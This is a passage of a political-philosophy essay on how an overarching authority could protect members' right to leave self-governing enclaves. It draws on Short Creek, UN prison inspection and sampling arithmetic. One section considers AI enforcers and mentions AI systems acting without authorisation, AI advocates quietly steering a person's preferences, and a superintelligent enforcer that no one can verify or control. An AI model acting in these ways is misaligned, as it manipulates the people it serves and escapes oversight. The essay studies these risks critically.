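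Refusing recognition is more precise. Neighbours could refuse to collect the elders' debts, return runaways or accept their constable's arrest warrants. Arizona did something similar to individual marshals. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Court Issues Order in Lawsuit Against the Twin Cities*, by April 2017 the state's police standards board had voted to revoke the licences of six of the seven officers and refused to license the seventh.

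Having no enforcer above the communities is the option closest to Kukathas's view, although he does keep a state. The 1953 raid supports his distrust of higher authorities, and some former members fondly remember growing up in Short Creek before Jeffs. But members who had been content under Jeffs's father had no protection against Jeffs when he took over. Kukathas says nobody may hold them by force, but he doesn't give anyone a firm duty to free them.

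The most promising arrangement combines several enforcers. Courts would decide what the guarantees require, a small central force would carry out their orders, and neighbouring enclaves would refuse to recognise officials who defied the courts. An outside body could report on all three.

### Would UniGov really burn the city?

*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* relies on a much simpler method, the threat to burn any city that uses even slight coercion to keep a member. Alexander probably did not mean this as a detailed penal code, but the idea deserves serious attention because if everyone believed the threat, no one would have to carry it out. Leaders would watch their own zealots closely and give Jonas his identity card within the hour.

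But the elders have good reason to doubt the threat. To punish them for locking up a card, UniGov would have to ruin everyone in the city, including Jonas's parents and several hundred children. Its soldiers might refuse, and people in other enclaves would be horrified. The elders could test the threat with a small violation. If UniGov let that pass, they would believe the threat even less.

The threat also gives people dangerous incentives. An elder who has already threatened Jonas can't make the punishment any worse by killing him to keep him quiet. Jonas has a strong reason not to complain if doing so could destroy his parents' town. UniGov depends on such complaints to find out about coercion, so a harsher penalty may lead it to discover fewer cases.

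Enforcers can also act on false or mistaken reports. The hoax call behind the Texas raid still led investigators to pregnant underage girls, according to a timeline from iNFOnews, but a sincere report may lead officials to an innocent family. Investigators who make that mistake can apologise and leave, while a mistaken decision to burn a city can't be reversed.

A smaller penalty that people expect to suffer would probably deter them more than a severe one they think unlikely. Suppose an elder thinks there is one chance in a thousand that UniGov will burn the city, and nine chances in ten that he will lose his post if he keeps Jonas's card. The second risk is much more likely to change his mind.

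### Penalties aimed at officials

The authority could begin with an order to one official and go further only when he or his colleagues disobeyed:

| Step | Trigger | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Order | A judge finds a member's complaint credible | Gives the responsible official one day to return the papers or let the person go |
| 2. Personal fine | He misses the deadline | Fines him, and forbids the enclave to pay for him |
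| 3. Loss of office | He disobeys again or lies to the judge | Bars him from police, court and leadership posts |
| 4. Monitor | Judges uphold three complaints in two years, or his replacement does the same thing | Sends a monitor and puts outsiders in charge of police hiring |
| 5. Outside officers | The monitor reports a year of deliberate disobedience | Takes over the local policing that affects the guarantees, for one year at a time |
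| 6. Arrest | Someone uses force to resist any of these steps | Arrests the people who used force |

These steps are for making officials obey, and nobody in danger should have to wait for them. If the elders withheld Jonas's insulin, officers would get him out first and deal with the elders afterwards. The authority would not cut off food, power or medicine at any step.

Colorado City's history suggests that the third step needs a fourth, because dismissing an officer achieves little if the same church chooses the next one. Between 2003 and 2017 Arizona took away the licences of six other members of the Marshal's Office, three of whom had refused to cooperate with state investigators. The abuses went on, and as late as 2014 the towns were still hiring marshals on religious grounds.

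The fifth step would cost more than ordinary policing, and Holland worried that residents would bear that cost. The authority should pay it, because the residents did not choose to break the rules. Fining a whole town would also make such residents pay. A payment of $1.6 million spread over 7,500 people comes to about $213 each, and the residents whom the marshals had mistreated would owe as much as the marshals.

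Personal fines would also do little to a Hutterite elder, who owns almost nothing, so the authority would have to go straight to removing him from office. Someone like Jeffs is even harder to stop, because his power comes from his followers' belief rather than an office, and he kept sending them messages from prison. The authority can punish him for ordering an official to hold someone, if it can prove that he gave the order. In the Colorado City case, the appeals court let the government use church leaders' statements against the town because the leaders and the town had conspired, and an archipelago's judges would need a similar rule.

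Every enforcement step should also be reversible. For example, a monitor could leave after two years without a serious violation, once a judge had heard from current and former residents, some of them in private.

### What if the enforcer has oppressed the group?

Even restrained enforcement may be wrong, depending on who carries it out. Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, argues that feminist critics of group autonomy, including Nussbaum and Shachar, overlook the difference between oppressed groups and others, and picture the state as a neutral body that can step in wherever a group treats women unfairly. He thinks asking Israel to reduce the power of Jewish religious leaders over marriage and divorce among Jews is very different from letting a mostly Jewish legislature rewrite the family law of Israel's Muslims.

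He defines a group as oppressed when its members suffer violations of their basic rights, severely reduced economic opportunities, or considerable discrimination by public and economic institutions. They suffer these harms because they belong to the group, and there is little reason to expect the harms to end unless the state acts. Members usually cannot choose or change their membership, and the wider society often looks down on them.

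Spinner-Halev accepts that rules which discriminate against women are unjust. He argues that it is also unjust for an oppressor to impose reform on the people it oppresses, and that avoiding this second injustice is often more important. Imposed reform may also harm the women it is meant to help. In most circumstances he would therefore let Muslims in India and Israel, and Native American tribes such as the Santa Clara Pueblo, keep such laws if they wish. He would have the state do more to empower all women in the country and encourage the Muslim communities to decide together about reform.

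He quotes Nussbaum's view that no religious group may legitimately claim a power of "denying any fundamental right of any individual". This doesn't fully answer his question of whether this particular state may correct the injustice.

A better reply is that a group's leaders may not speak for all its members. Spinner-Halev wants an oppressed group to keep or change its rules "as the group sees fit", but he also reports the feminist complaint that group rights often give power to particular leaders, who are often men with traditional views. If women had no say in a rule, the leaders' support for it doesn't show what the group as a whole thinks. When a woman inside the group asks an outside court for help, as Julia Martinez did, it is also misleading to say that only outsiders want the reform. Women in the group may suffer discrimination from both the state and the group, and the state's duty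 to end its own discrimination doesn't explain why it should ignore the group's.

The sect in Short Creek could try to use this objection. The towns' lawyers called the federal case a vendetta against polygamists' beliefs, and the sect had lived through the 1953 raid and the removal of its children in Texas. But in Short Creek the sect controlled the police, and its opponents had to wait for water. Spinner-Halev also doesn't treat every unpopular group as oppressed, and he thinks conservative religious groups with their own schools and churches threaten their daughters' autonomy more than immigrant families do.

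His argument is strongest against rewriting an oppressed enclave's rules on marriage or inheritance. He defends the autonomy of Native American tribes partly because women can leave them, so his argument gives much less support to leaders who hold captives. If people from the capital had persecuted Jonas's community for a century, the authority should still free him, but it would do better to send judges and officers from other enclaves, including some from his own people, than soldiers from the capital.

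### The layer nobody can leave

Every solution so far depends on a body that can overrule any enclave. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls this the "non-exitable enforcement layer". Protecting the right to leave any community requires an authority that nobody can leave. Hanna can move from her enclave to the open city, and from there to any town that will accept her, but she will live under the same authority in all of them.

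Exit rights need somebody to enforce them. Even if abundance makes cooperation more beneficial than conflict, an enclave that wants to keep its workers may have no incentive to let them go. According to the survey, this need for an enforcer is probably not a fatal problem, because classical liberals already accept a state in that role.

The authority has to bind even communities that reject it. If enclaves could withdraw by majority vote, an enclave of 100 adults could vote 60 to 40 to leave, and the 40 who voted to stay would lose their protection, as would all the children. Leaders who wanted to trap people would be the first to hold such a vote.

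Designers of archipelagos exempt enclaves from the limits on an ordinary state because people can leave. Nobody can leave the authority that enforces the guarantees, so those limits still apply to it, though designers don't always recognize this. A monastery may do without elections or a free press, but the authority needs both, along with courts that can rule against it.

A narrow mandate would help, perhaps one limited to enforcing a short written list of guarantees and keeping the peace between enclaves. Alexander's UniGov goes further, and its power over spillovers could revive the fights over indirect harm that he designed it to end. A faction could say that a neighbouring enclave's schools spread hatred across the border and ask UniGov to close them. Limiting that power to physical harms such as pollution and disease would keep out most of these arguments, but officials would still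 disagree about where enforcing exit becomes imposing values.

Dividing the authority's powers would make them harder to abuse. In Short Creek, a Utah court controlled the land trust, an Arizona board controlled police licences, the Justice Department brought the case, a jury judged the facts, and an appeals court reviewed the result. None of them could have taken over the towns alone. The division also caused delay, with twelve years passing between the takeover of the trust and the federal order. An archipelago could avoid some of this delay by letting a single judge order the release of one person, while requiring several bodies to agree before anyone replaced an enclave's police. Human soldiers can also refuse an unjust order, a check that might disappear if AI systems did the enforcing.

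Enclaves should have seats on the body that governs the authority, so that its members remember why enclaves want to be different. But the enclaves' delegates will mostly be leaders, who may share an interest in making it harder to leave. If 40 enclaves had one seat each, 21 delegates could vote to halve the leaving payment. Former members should therefore elect some delegates of their own, and any change that weakened a guarantee should need a majority of each group of delegates. Former members might be bitter and too eager to intervene, so their delegates should not be able to authorise force alone. Members who stay but disagree with their leaders would still lack a delegate unless enclaves chose theirs by secret ballot.

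None of these rules will matter if the authority is strong enough to ignore them, so the amount of force it has is important too. If 40 enclaves could each raise 500 fighters, an authority with 5,000 could easily overcome one enclave that held captives. But if it tried to rule them all, 21 of them together could raise 10,500 against it.

This balance works only while the enclaves are roughly equal in strength. If one enclave could raise 30,000 fighters, the authority would need more than that to free anyone held there. An authority that strong could dominate the other 39 enclaves, which could raise only 19,500 fighters between them. The survey expects advanced AI to create differences in capability that may be far larger than this, and it leaves open what kind of institution could control the strongest party without endangering everyone else.

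## Could an AI system be the enforcer?

Because the elders had appointed the constable, he sent Jonas home. If the overarching authority gave the constable's job to an AI system that answered to nobody in the enclave, Jonas could speak to it in the milking shed at five in the morning and be gone before breakfast. It would check that no judge had ordered him to stay, issue a new identity card, send a car, and warn the elders that anyone who blocked the road would lose his post.

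### What an AI enforcer would add

| What the system offers | How it would help | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Takes complaints in every enclave, in any language, at any hour | A bad instruction reaches every enclave too |
| Consistency | Gives a poor widow the same answer as the only midwife | Repeats one mistake in every similar case |
| No local loyalties | Has no cousins in the town, and the elders can't dismiss it | Whoever controls it has no local officers to win over |
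| Cheap advocates | Every child and every dissenter can have one | An advocate that talks to her daily may change what she wants |

The largest gain from using AI may be affordable advocates. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes AI agents as low-cost representatives that could find partners, establish facts and negotiate for people who could never afford to do so themselves. Hanna's AI advocate could ask forty enclaves in one evening whether they would take her and on what terms, which a human official with two hundred cases could not do.

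But the survey also warns that it is hard to tell an AI that represents a person's preferences from one that subtly shapes them, and harder to police this when everyone has an AI. If Hanna's advocate mentioned the open city after every quarrel with her mother and never after a happy day, it would be steering her without lying. If the elders supplied the advocate, it could steer her toward staying. She should at least be able to change advocates and to see a human official who has no connection with any of them.

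If one AI system decided for every enclave, its errors would also affect all of them at once. Suppose each of 40 enclaves has its own human judge, who has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a vow cancels the right to leave. On average, two enclaves will have a judge who gets it wrong. People there can appeal, and judges elsewhere may notice. If the AI system has the same 5% chance of making this mistake, the average is still two, but there is a 95% chance that no enclave is affected and a 5% chance that all of them are, with no judge elsewhere who reads the rule correctly.

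An AI enforcer would also be easier to capture. A faction that seized a human authority would have to persuade or replace hundreds of officers, but with an AI enforcer it might need to change only one line of the rules. For example, it could require unmarried women to get a guardian's permission to travel, and the rule could be in force everywhere by the next morning.

Present systems are not reliable enough for the job. They still make mistakes, and they sometimes do things that nobody authorised them to do.

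Even with better systems, the authority could limit the damage by letting the AI help people leave but never keep anyone in. If it wrongly sends a car for Jonas's mother, she can tell the driver to go away, but she may have no other way out if it wrongly refuses her one. Human judges would still decide whether to hold a suspect, quarantine a patient or move a young child, and human officers would deal with anyone who blocked the road. This would be slower than a fully automatic enforcer, but a single bad instruction could do much less harm.

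### When one side is far more capable

These precautions assume that the authority can get Jonas out. The survey points out that exit means little if a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field), or whoever controls one, can easily block it. Such a future would have lost its value for people who hope for many free communities.

An AI system could help block exit without anyone being physically confined. If the elders had a much better AI than the authority, it might predict that Jonas was going to ask for a car weeks before he did. It could find a flaw in each document the authority issued, suggest that the elders offer his parents a better house, and argue for staying more persuasively than his advocate argued for his freedom to choose. Some of these steps would be lawful, since nobody can forbid an elder to make a good case for staying. To protect Jonas,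 the authority would have to give him an advocate about as capable as the elders' AI, and it might not have one.

The survey expresses hope for technology that makes it easier to defend what one has than to take what others have, so that small communities could survive beside powerful ones. It acknowledges that power may become concentrated if such technology is impossible or comes too late. Even if it does arrive, defences that keep a conqueror out of an enclave may also keep out the officers who have come for Jonas. An archipelago would need enclaves that are hard to conquer but easy to leave, and a general advantage for defence would only make them hard to conquer.

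The authority could instead make its own AI stronger than all the enclaves combined. Everyone's right to leave would then depend on that system continuing to respect it. The survey notes a problem with bargains between humanity and a superintelligence: people who can't read an AI's mind might not trust any deal it proposes, and if they could read it well enough to check, they could probably build an AI that shared their aims in the first place. The same is true of an enforcer, so a written list of guarantees doesn't help unless somebody can verify that the system will still follow the list when nobody can force it to.

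The list should also be possible to change, since the people who wrote it will have made mistakes. The survey suggests constitutions as a model, because they are hard to amend but not unchangeable. It also predicts that the idea of leaving will become unclear in the far future. For example, a traveller between stars might arrive to find that the community no longer resembled the one she had chosen.

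### Would an AI that represents a culture represent its dissenters?

Ramsahoye would give AI a part in making the rules as well. He wants the world's states to become something like a democratic federation, and suggests a "moral parliament" of AI representatives, one for each culture. Each would model its culture's values, goals and fears, argue on its behalf, and might have some form of legal personhood. The representatives would mediate disputes and look for consensus. One method he mentions is to blend the cultures' values into new ones that every participant would recognise as adequately reflecting its own contribution. He thinks AI representatives may be necessary because the bargaining would be too complex for people.

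In Judith's enclave, the charter and the elders' sermons say that girls leave school at eleven. Of the 100 adults, 60 agree and 40 do not. If the enclave's representative in this parliament had learned the culture from its official texts, it would never mention the 40. A representative that had interviewed everybody would know about them, but if its job was to state a single position, it would still argue for the rule. Greater accuracy doesn't solve this, because the problem is treating the culture as having one opinion. A blend of all the cultures' values would then leave Judith out twice, once when her enclave's position was settled and again when the parliament combined it with the others.

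The representative could report divisions, or the 40 could have their own representative. Either would help Judith. But many dissenters hide their doubts, as the nine former Hutterites did, and an AI can't report doubts it hasn't been told about. If it tried to infer them from people's behaviour, its reports could expose those dissenters. Jonas wants to stop belonging to the culture that the AI represents, so he needs his own delegate, as former members do.

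Ramsahoye also endorses the Internet Government, a Society Library project that seems to be at an early stage. It would represent "perspectives, not people". Citizens would upload arguments and research, and the system would classify them, identify logical fallacies and show where values conflict. A proposal would pass if a mathematical test showed that it addressed all legitimate concerns, whatever the majority thought.

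This design suits Judith better than one AI per culture. Her argument for longer schooling would count even if she were the only person in the enclave to make it, and perhaps nobody would need to know it was hers. But somebody must still decide which concerns are legitimate, and the elders will say that hers is not. The design is also of little use to a captive, because it could record every argument for free movement without any record that one man's identity card is in a safe. Ramsahoye would allow non-violent intervention in such cases, but he doesn't say what it would involve.

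### When a group wants to harm one of its members

An AI might represent every member perfectly and still be dangerous to some of them. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) considers what would happen if people built a powerful AI that did what a group wanted. Suppose 51% of the group agree about everything and think it would be mildly pleasant if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. An AI that always chose the option that beats every other option in a majority vote would then hurt the 49%.

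Ordinary majorities have the same votes, but persecuting 49% of a country may start a civil war, and people who barely care will not risk one. A sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk. The point applies to small enclaves too. Many of Judith's neighbours might like her to be quiet, but they have work to do and don't want to spend their evenings watching her. If a machine would do it for them, their unwillingness to make the effort would no longer protect her.

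One possible answer is to make the majority bargain. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In a later version, each person has a delegate in a parliament, and the delegates negotiate as if one vote, drawn by lottery, would decide everything, though no lottery takes place. Under that assumption, a majority that ignored a minority would risk getting the minority's favourite outcome.

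In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg shows that this gives extra power to people who want to hurt others. In an invented parliament of 100 delegates, one represents a fanatic who sincerely wants everybody else to suffer, and the harm he wants for each of them scores 1,000. The others must bargain as if there were a 1% chance of this, which is an expected harm of 10. They would therefore do better to accept a certain harm of 9, if the fanatic will settle for that. If he wanted a harm of 100,000, they would have reason to accept 900, so he can demand more by wanting to do more harm. Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so better AI would not remove the problem.

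His remedy is to give each person a say over other people's wishes about her. The AI would ignore a preference about someone unless it expressed concern for her well-being or she would approve of the AI taking it into account. Everyone would have the same protection. The fanatic could no longer threaten the others, because his wish to hurt them would not count.

In a later post, Cederborg argues that such an AI would no longer simply do what the group wants. He imagines Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles. Everybody else wants Dave to stop liking it, and the AI could change him without side effects. An AI that served the group would change him, while one that gave him a say in which wishes about him it acted on would leave him alone. A right to leave works much the same way, because it takes one decision about each member away from everybody else.

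The remedy works well against people who hate those they want to harm, but less well against Hanna's father, who wants her to marry because he believes it will make her happy and save her soul. He is concerned for her well-being in the ordinary sense, so the AI would take his wish into account. The elders could claim the same concern for Jonas in wanting to keep him. To protect the right to leave, the rule would have to let an adult veto other people's wishes about where she lives and whom she marries, however loving those wishes are.

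Even a veto would leave some problems unsolved. Ruth is ten, and somebody would have to decide how much her approval counts. A member whose makers had designed her never to want to leave might approve of everything. Many wishes also concern more than one person. If Hanna left with her children, their father's wish to see them would concern him and the children as well as her. Cederborg considers this kind of influence necessary for safety but not sufficient.

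A commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* objected that developers are more likely to build AI that follows its owners' instructions than AI that serves all of humanity. Cederborg replied that the first could lead to the second. The people in control might use an obedient AI to hold off competitors, and then hurry to build something permanent before they lost power to people with other values. The commenter may well be right about what developers will build first, but that would hardly reassure Jonas, because the obedient AI would guard the safe for the elders if they owned it.

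### Markets, votes and federated levels

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib would rather keep and adapt the institutions that liberal countries already have. Their paper *Liberalism Forever* (2026) compares those who now predict catastrophe with Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, such as falling wages and concentrated wealth, but failed to foresee how elections and markets would respond to them. Goldstein and Salib expect similar responses to advanced AI, and they think markets and democracy are still the best way to find them.

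They imagine a civilisation spread over many planets, some of them fairly isolated and self-governing, and they don't want one government with the same laws for everybody. Above the planets is a hierarchy of federated levels whose rules become weaker as they cover more territory. At a very broad level, large regions agree only on the ground rules needed for peaceful relations.

This resembles an archipelago. If a planet's own government enforced the right to leave, a resident it was holding would have nobody else to appeal to, so the right belongs at a wider level, where the rules in this arrangement are weakest. The right is also not obviously one of the ground rules for peace, since an enclave can trade with all its neighbours and threaten none of them while it keeps Jonas in the dairy. The paper doesn't discuss a resident who wants to leave. Its arrangement could accommodate one if the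 widest level had few rules but enough force to apply them, but that again raises the problem of controlling that force.

Goldstein and Salib value elections partly because voters don't need to know the best policy. Voters need only notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. They argue that this matters more as it becomes easier to make a bad policy permanent. By the same reasoning, people should be able to replace an AI enforcer at fixed intervals without first proving exactly what it got wrong. Goldstein and Salib also consider an AI that reflects on morality far faster than people can. In a liberal society it could propose policies and defend them in public, but it would have no special power to impose them. The same limit would be sensible for Ramsahoye's parliament.

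They doubt that AI will let somebody fix a set of values for ever. That scenario depends on an institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance", and they say none has ever existed. Separate branches of government, elections and individual rights exist partly to prevent one. But an enforcer that could overpower any enclave might come close to such dominance, so those checks would have to be in place before anyone switched it on.

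Elections have a weakness of their own once AI systems can vote. Goldstein and Salib point out that making new AIs is cheap and that their makers can largely choose their political views, so whoever bought the most computing power could buy the result. They suggest several safeguards:

- deny the vote to AIs that only carry out a particular person's wishes
- limit AIs to a fixed share of the total vote
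- limit how fast AIs may reproduce, or require random variation in the views of new ones
- put such rules in a constitution, where an ordinary majority can't change them.

Limiting AIs to a small share of the vote may not stop an enclave's elders from overriding the human majority. Suppose that 55 of 100 human adults vote to change the form of government and 45, including the elders, vote to keep it. If AIs may cast a fifth of all votes, they add 25. If the elders own all the AIs and the AIs vote as they do, the elders win by 70 to 55. Denying an AI a vote is safer when it only repeats its owner's opinion. The question is harder when an AI has aims and perhaps interests of its own, because it might then be as much an internal minority as Judith is.

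### A separate world for each person

All these proposals try to protect people from the groups they live in, whereas *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) would do away with the group. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can combine the values of all humanity without sacrificing some people's interests, so he suggests that superintelligent AI give each person a simulated universe and keep adjusting it to that person's wishes. People might live there as software, or they might experience it while robots looked after their bodies. The other inhabitants could be characters with no inner life, like those in a video game. People who agreed on a universe's values could also share one, with a "divorce" option in case they stopped agreeing.

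In a simulated universe of her own, Judith could not be outvoted, she would always have somewhere to go, and no elder could punish her for leaving by evicting her parents. But she wants her real neighbours to send their daughters to school, and simulated characters who already agree with her would not replace them. Hanna would still miss her real mother, however kind the simulated one was.

Private universes would also need an enforcer. In Yampolskiy's proposal, a superintelligence runs the physical world and divides its resources among the universes. He lists its safety as an unsolved problem, along with the risk that people might try to sabotage other universes. A related plan, *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, would give people separate utopias and AI advocates. Cederborg objected that some of these advocates would be clever AIs trying to hurt other people, because the people they served wanted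 that. He also objected that the plan described no mechanism that would protect the victims.

Yampolskiy also thinks it is probably desirable for people to forget that they are in a simulation, so that they don't start to feel that nothing is real. Someone who has forgotten this can't ask to leave, even if she is allowed to, because she lacks the first of Galston's conditions, knowledge that there is any other way to live. The system would have to remind her from time to time and ask whether she wanted to stay, much as an official might offer an islander a month on the mainland.

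Yampolskiy does not discuss children. Suppose a couple who share a universe have a daughter. For them to have a child at all, she must be a person with an inner life, and she would then be living in a world her parents designed for themselves. The AI could give her a universe of her own at birth, but a baby has no settled values for it to match. The AI would have to choose her upbringing, and would later be satisfying wishes it had produced. If she stayed with her parents, somebody would have to decide what they must teach her, whether she would hear about other universes, and how old she must be to use the divorce option.

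## How can members' rights be checked without watching everyone?

Whether people or an AI system enforce the guarantees, they first have to find out who needs help. Jonas, the dairy worker whose identity card is in the elders' safe, can't telephone without somebody noticing, and an outsider driving past would see only a healthy man tending cows. If the overarching authority put a camera in every room, it would probably find him within a week. It would also record Judith planning her campaign for the girls' school, a couple quarrelling and a nun at prayer. Elders who got hold of the recordings would know who had doubts. The authority therefore needs a way to learn that somebody is holding Jonas while learning almost nothing about his neighbours.

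### Prison inspection

The closest working model is prison inspection under the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002). Countries that join accept visits from an international body of 25 experts, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, and from an independent body that each country sets up at home. Both have much the same powers:

- They may enter any place of detention and see information about how many people it holds and how staff treat them.
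- They choose which places to visit and whom to interview.
- They may talk to people in private, without witnesses.
- No official may punish anyone for telling them something, "whether true or false".

False statements are protected because otherwise a prison governor could call every complainant a liar and punish him for lying. A government can keep the Subcommittee out of a particular prison only temporarily and only for urgent reasons, such as serious disorder there.

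The treaty does not use the word "unannounced", but it lets the Subcommittee choose which places to visit. Governments know when it is coming to their country, but it can arrive at a prison without warning. In Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Postpones First 2025 Visit*, its chair, María Luisa Romero, describes its work as "conducting unannounced visits". An archipelago's law should explicitly include the right to make such visits. Another UN body, the Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, was due in South Korea on 23 November 2026 and wanted to arrive at prisons without notice. According to The Korea Times' *UN detention experts' visit to Korea postponed amid dispute over unannounced inspections* (2026), the government postponed the visit after the group refused its request to name the sites beforehand. The group's own rules call for surprise visits, but Korea replied that those rules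 were not legally binding.

An authority could not simply copy prison inspection, because inspectors in an enclave would have to find out who was captive. Prison inspectors already know who is locked up and mainly need to find out how staff treat them. The treaty covers only places that some authority forbids people to leave, so it might not cover Jonas's dairy, where nobody has ordered him to stay. Even for existing institutions, the treaty's scope is disputed enough that the Subcommittee decided in 2023 to consult the public about it.

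A farmhouse is also a home, and officials who could walk into any bedroom without notice would do some of the same harm as the cameras. The authority could let them freely enter the buildings that the enclave runs, such as the dairy, the clinic and the school, and have them hold interviews in a van or a spare room. They would need a resident's invitation or a judge's order to enter a home.

### Does inspection work?

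The main evidence comes from *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), in which Richard Carver and Lisa Handley compared 16 countries over 30 years. They scored each country's laws and practices, and how common, widespread and severe torture was. Lower levels of torture were most strongly linked to what police and guards actually did when they detained people. The Association for the Prevention of Torture, which campaigns for independent monitoring, reports that such monitoring also had a clear effect. It acknowledges that the study did not set out to evaluate monitoring bodies under the protocol. Only two of the countries had a working national body of this kind for part of the period.

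Petersen objects in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* that Carver and Handley did not analyse how the different measures affect one another. A government that admits inspectors may also be training its police and prosecuting torturers, so it is hard to tell which measure helped. Their study still gives an authority some reason to expect that inspection would reduce abuse in an enclave's police cells, but it is much weaker evidence about people who live at home with their families.

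The simplest way for a government to evade inspection is to refuse entry. The Subcommittee suspended a visit to Australia in October 2022 after officials in New South Wales and Queensland reportedly barred it from some facilities. Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Terminates Visit To Australia* (2023) reports that the Subcommittee ended the visit the following February because two states still would not guarantee access, although the federal government had cooperated. The treaty binds every part of a federal country, but Australia's federal government had not secured the access the treaty requires. An overarching authority would have the same problem if it made commitments on behalf of enclaves it could not force to comply.

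Suspending a visit sometimes works. UTS's *UN torture prevention team halts an Australian visit. Why?* lists three earlier suspensions. The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture later resumed its visits to Azerbaijan and Ukraine, but it never finished its visit to Rwanda. The Subcommittee feared reprisals against the people it interviewed there, according to The Express Tribune's *UN anti-torture panel suspends Rwanda trip over 'obstructions'* (2017).

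Guards can also let inspectors in but hide prisoners from them. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine New Research Corroborates Secret Detentions* (2016) reports that Ukraine's security service secretly held people in its Kharkiv building, which the service denied. Former detainees said staff took them out of their cells to hide them from visiting officials, and registered those who needed emergency hospital care under false names. Viktor Ashykhin said guards moved him three times in 597 days to hide him from monitors, according to Kyiv Post's *Amnesty International*.

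Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International nevertheless gave a prosecutor a list of 16 people they believed were in the building. According to former detainees, the building held 18 people at the time, 15 of whom were on the list. Thirteen of the 18 were free within two weeks after the organisations published a report. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about a closed place from people who have been inside, even when the people in charge lie about it.

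Lack of money also limits inspections. UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026) records that the Subcommittee could afford only four of the eight visits it had planned for 2025. On those four visits, it interviewed more than 900 people in over 100 places.

The Subcommittee's reports are confidential unless the government concerned asks for publication, and by the end of 2025 governments had published 58 of 95. Sri Lanka had still not released its 2019 report when the Subcommittee returned in June 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *UN Anti-Torture Body To Assess Sri Lanka's Detention Reforms* (2026). Confidentiality may persuade governments to admit inspectors, but members of an enclave need the findings to decide whether to stay. Hope and Ludlow argue that a community owes its members any information that would bear on that decision,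 including whether it is violating other members' rights. But they reject a central inspector and would leave individuals and other communities to recognise violations. That would not help Jonas, because his neighbours see nothing wrong and nobody outside the community has met him.

The authority could give an enclave a month to reply to a report and then publish the report and the reply together. Leaving out names would not be enough to protect anonymity in a small place, where everyone would recognise a 29-year-old dairyman with diabetes.

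### How many interviews would it take?

Suppose an enclave has 5,000 members and 50 of them, or 1%, are captive. Inspectors choose 300 members at random and interview each one alone. Each interview has a 99% chance of being with someone who isn't captive, so the chance that all 300 are is about 0.99^300, or 5%. If every captive speaks freely, the inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of hearing from at least one.

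But frightened people often say that everything is fine. If only three captives in ten speak, each interview has only a 0.3% chance of revealing one:

| Captives who speak | Interviews | Chance of hearing from at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 95% |
| 3 in 10 | 300 | 59% |
| 3 in 10 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 6 in 10 | 500 | 95% |

(These figures treat each interview as a separate random draw. Because inspectors would not interview anyone twice, the real chances are slightly better.)

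The Subcommittee held fewer than a thousand interviews across four countries in 2025. Holding a thousand in one enclave would take ten officials two and a half working weeks at eight interviews each per day, and their visit would no longer be a surprise after the first morning.

Leaders will overstate what a clean inspection proves. If inspectors interview 300 people and find no captives, but only three in ten captives would tell an interviewer they are being held, the inspectors still cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the enclave has more than 160 captives.

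Inspectors will also mistake some free members for captives, because those members have just quarrelled with their parents or because the official misunderstood them. Suppose this happens with 1% of free members. Among 300 people, about 297 will be free, so there will be about three false alarms. The other three will be captives, but on average only 0.9 of them will speak. Inspectors will therefore get about three false reports for each true one, and if they sent the police every time, they would mostly frighten innocent families. Unless someone is in immediate danger, a different official should speak to the person again first. This would clear up many mistakes, although some real captives would become too frightened to stand by what they had said.

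Random interviews are a good way to find out which enclaves have a problem, but they leave most captives where they are. With 300 interviews a year, Jonas has a 6% chance of being chosen in any one year and would wait about 17 years on average. The authority needs other methods to reach each person.

The inspectors must also draw names from a register that the authority keeps, because elders who supplied the list could leave off anyone they were hiding.

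### Coaching and retaliation

The table shows that if captives were twice as willing to speak, inspectors would need only half as many interviews, so the reasons for their silence matter. The Kharkiv captors threatened people with severe consequences if they talked. The two organisations interviewed five former detainees, and two of them asked to remain anonymous even after they were free because they feared for themselves or their families.

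Elders can also coach members on what to say. If an official asks Jonas whether he is free to leave, he can recite that he is. But if the official asks him to fetch his identity card, he can't do so while the elders have it in the safe. The official can similarly ask how much money he has, when he last telephoned someone outside, and whether he can walk to the road with the official now. With a day's notice, the elders could hand out the cards and collect them afterwards, which is another reason to arrive unannounced. Several members using the same unusual sentence may also be a sign of coaching, though people who pray together every day tend to talk alike.

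These questions expose people who are lying out of fear. They do not reveal much about members who sincerely say they are content.

To protect people who speak, officials need to avoid drawing attention to them. If they interview Jonas on Monday and open the safe on Tuesday, the elders will know who complained. He would be one of hundreds who could have complained if officials interviewed 300 people and then asked to see everybody's card. Interviews should all last about the same time, since neighbours would notice if his took two hours and the others ten minutes. Officials should also return a month later to check whether anyone they spoke to has lost a job or a house. The United Nations protocol lets the Subcommittee propose short follow-up visits, which could serve this purpose.

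### Other ways to find someone

| Method | Whom it can reveal | Whom it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Private meeting at set ages | Everyone on the register, sooner or later | People whose trouble starts soon after a meeting |
| Embassy | Anyone who can get there | Jonas, who is 40 kilometres from a bus stop |
| Hidden distress signal | Anyone who has learned it and can reach an outsider | People whom no outsider sees or hears |
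| Interviews with leavers | Captives whom the leavers knew | Recent captives, and everyone in a place nobody leaves |
| Death and school records | Children who vanish from school, unusual deaths | Adults who are alive and silent |

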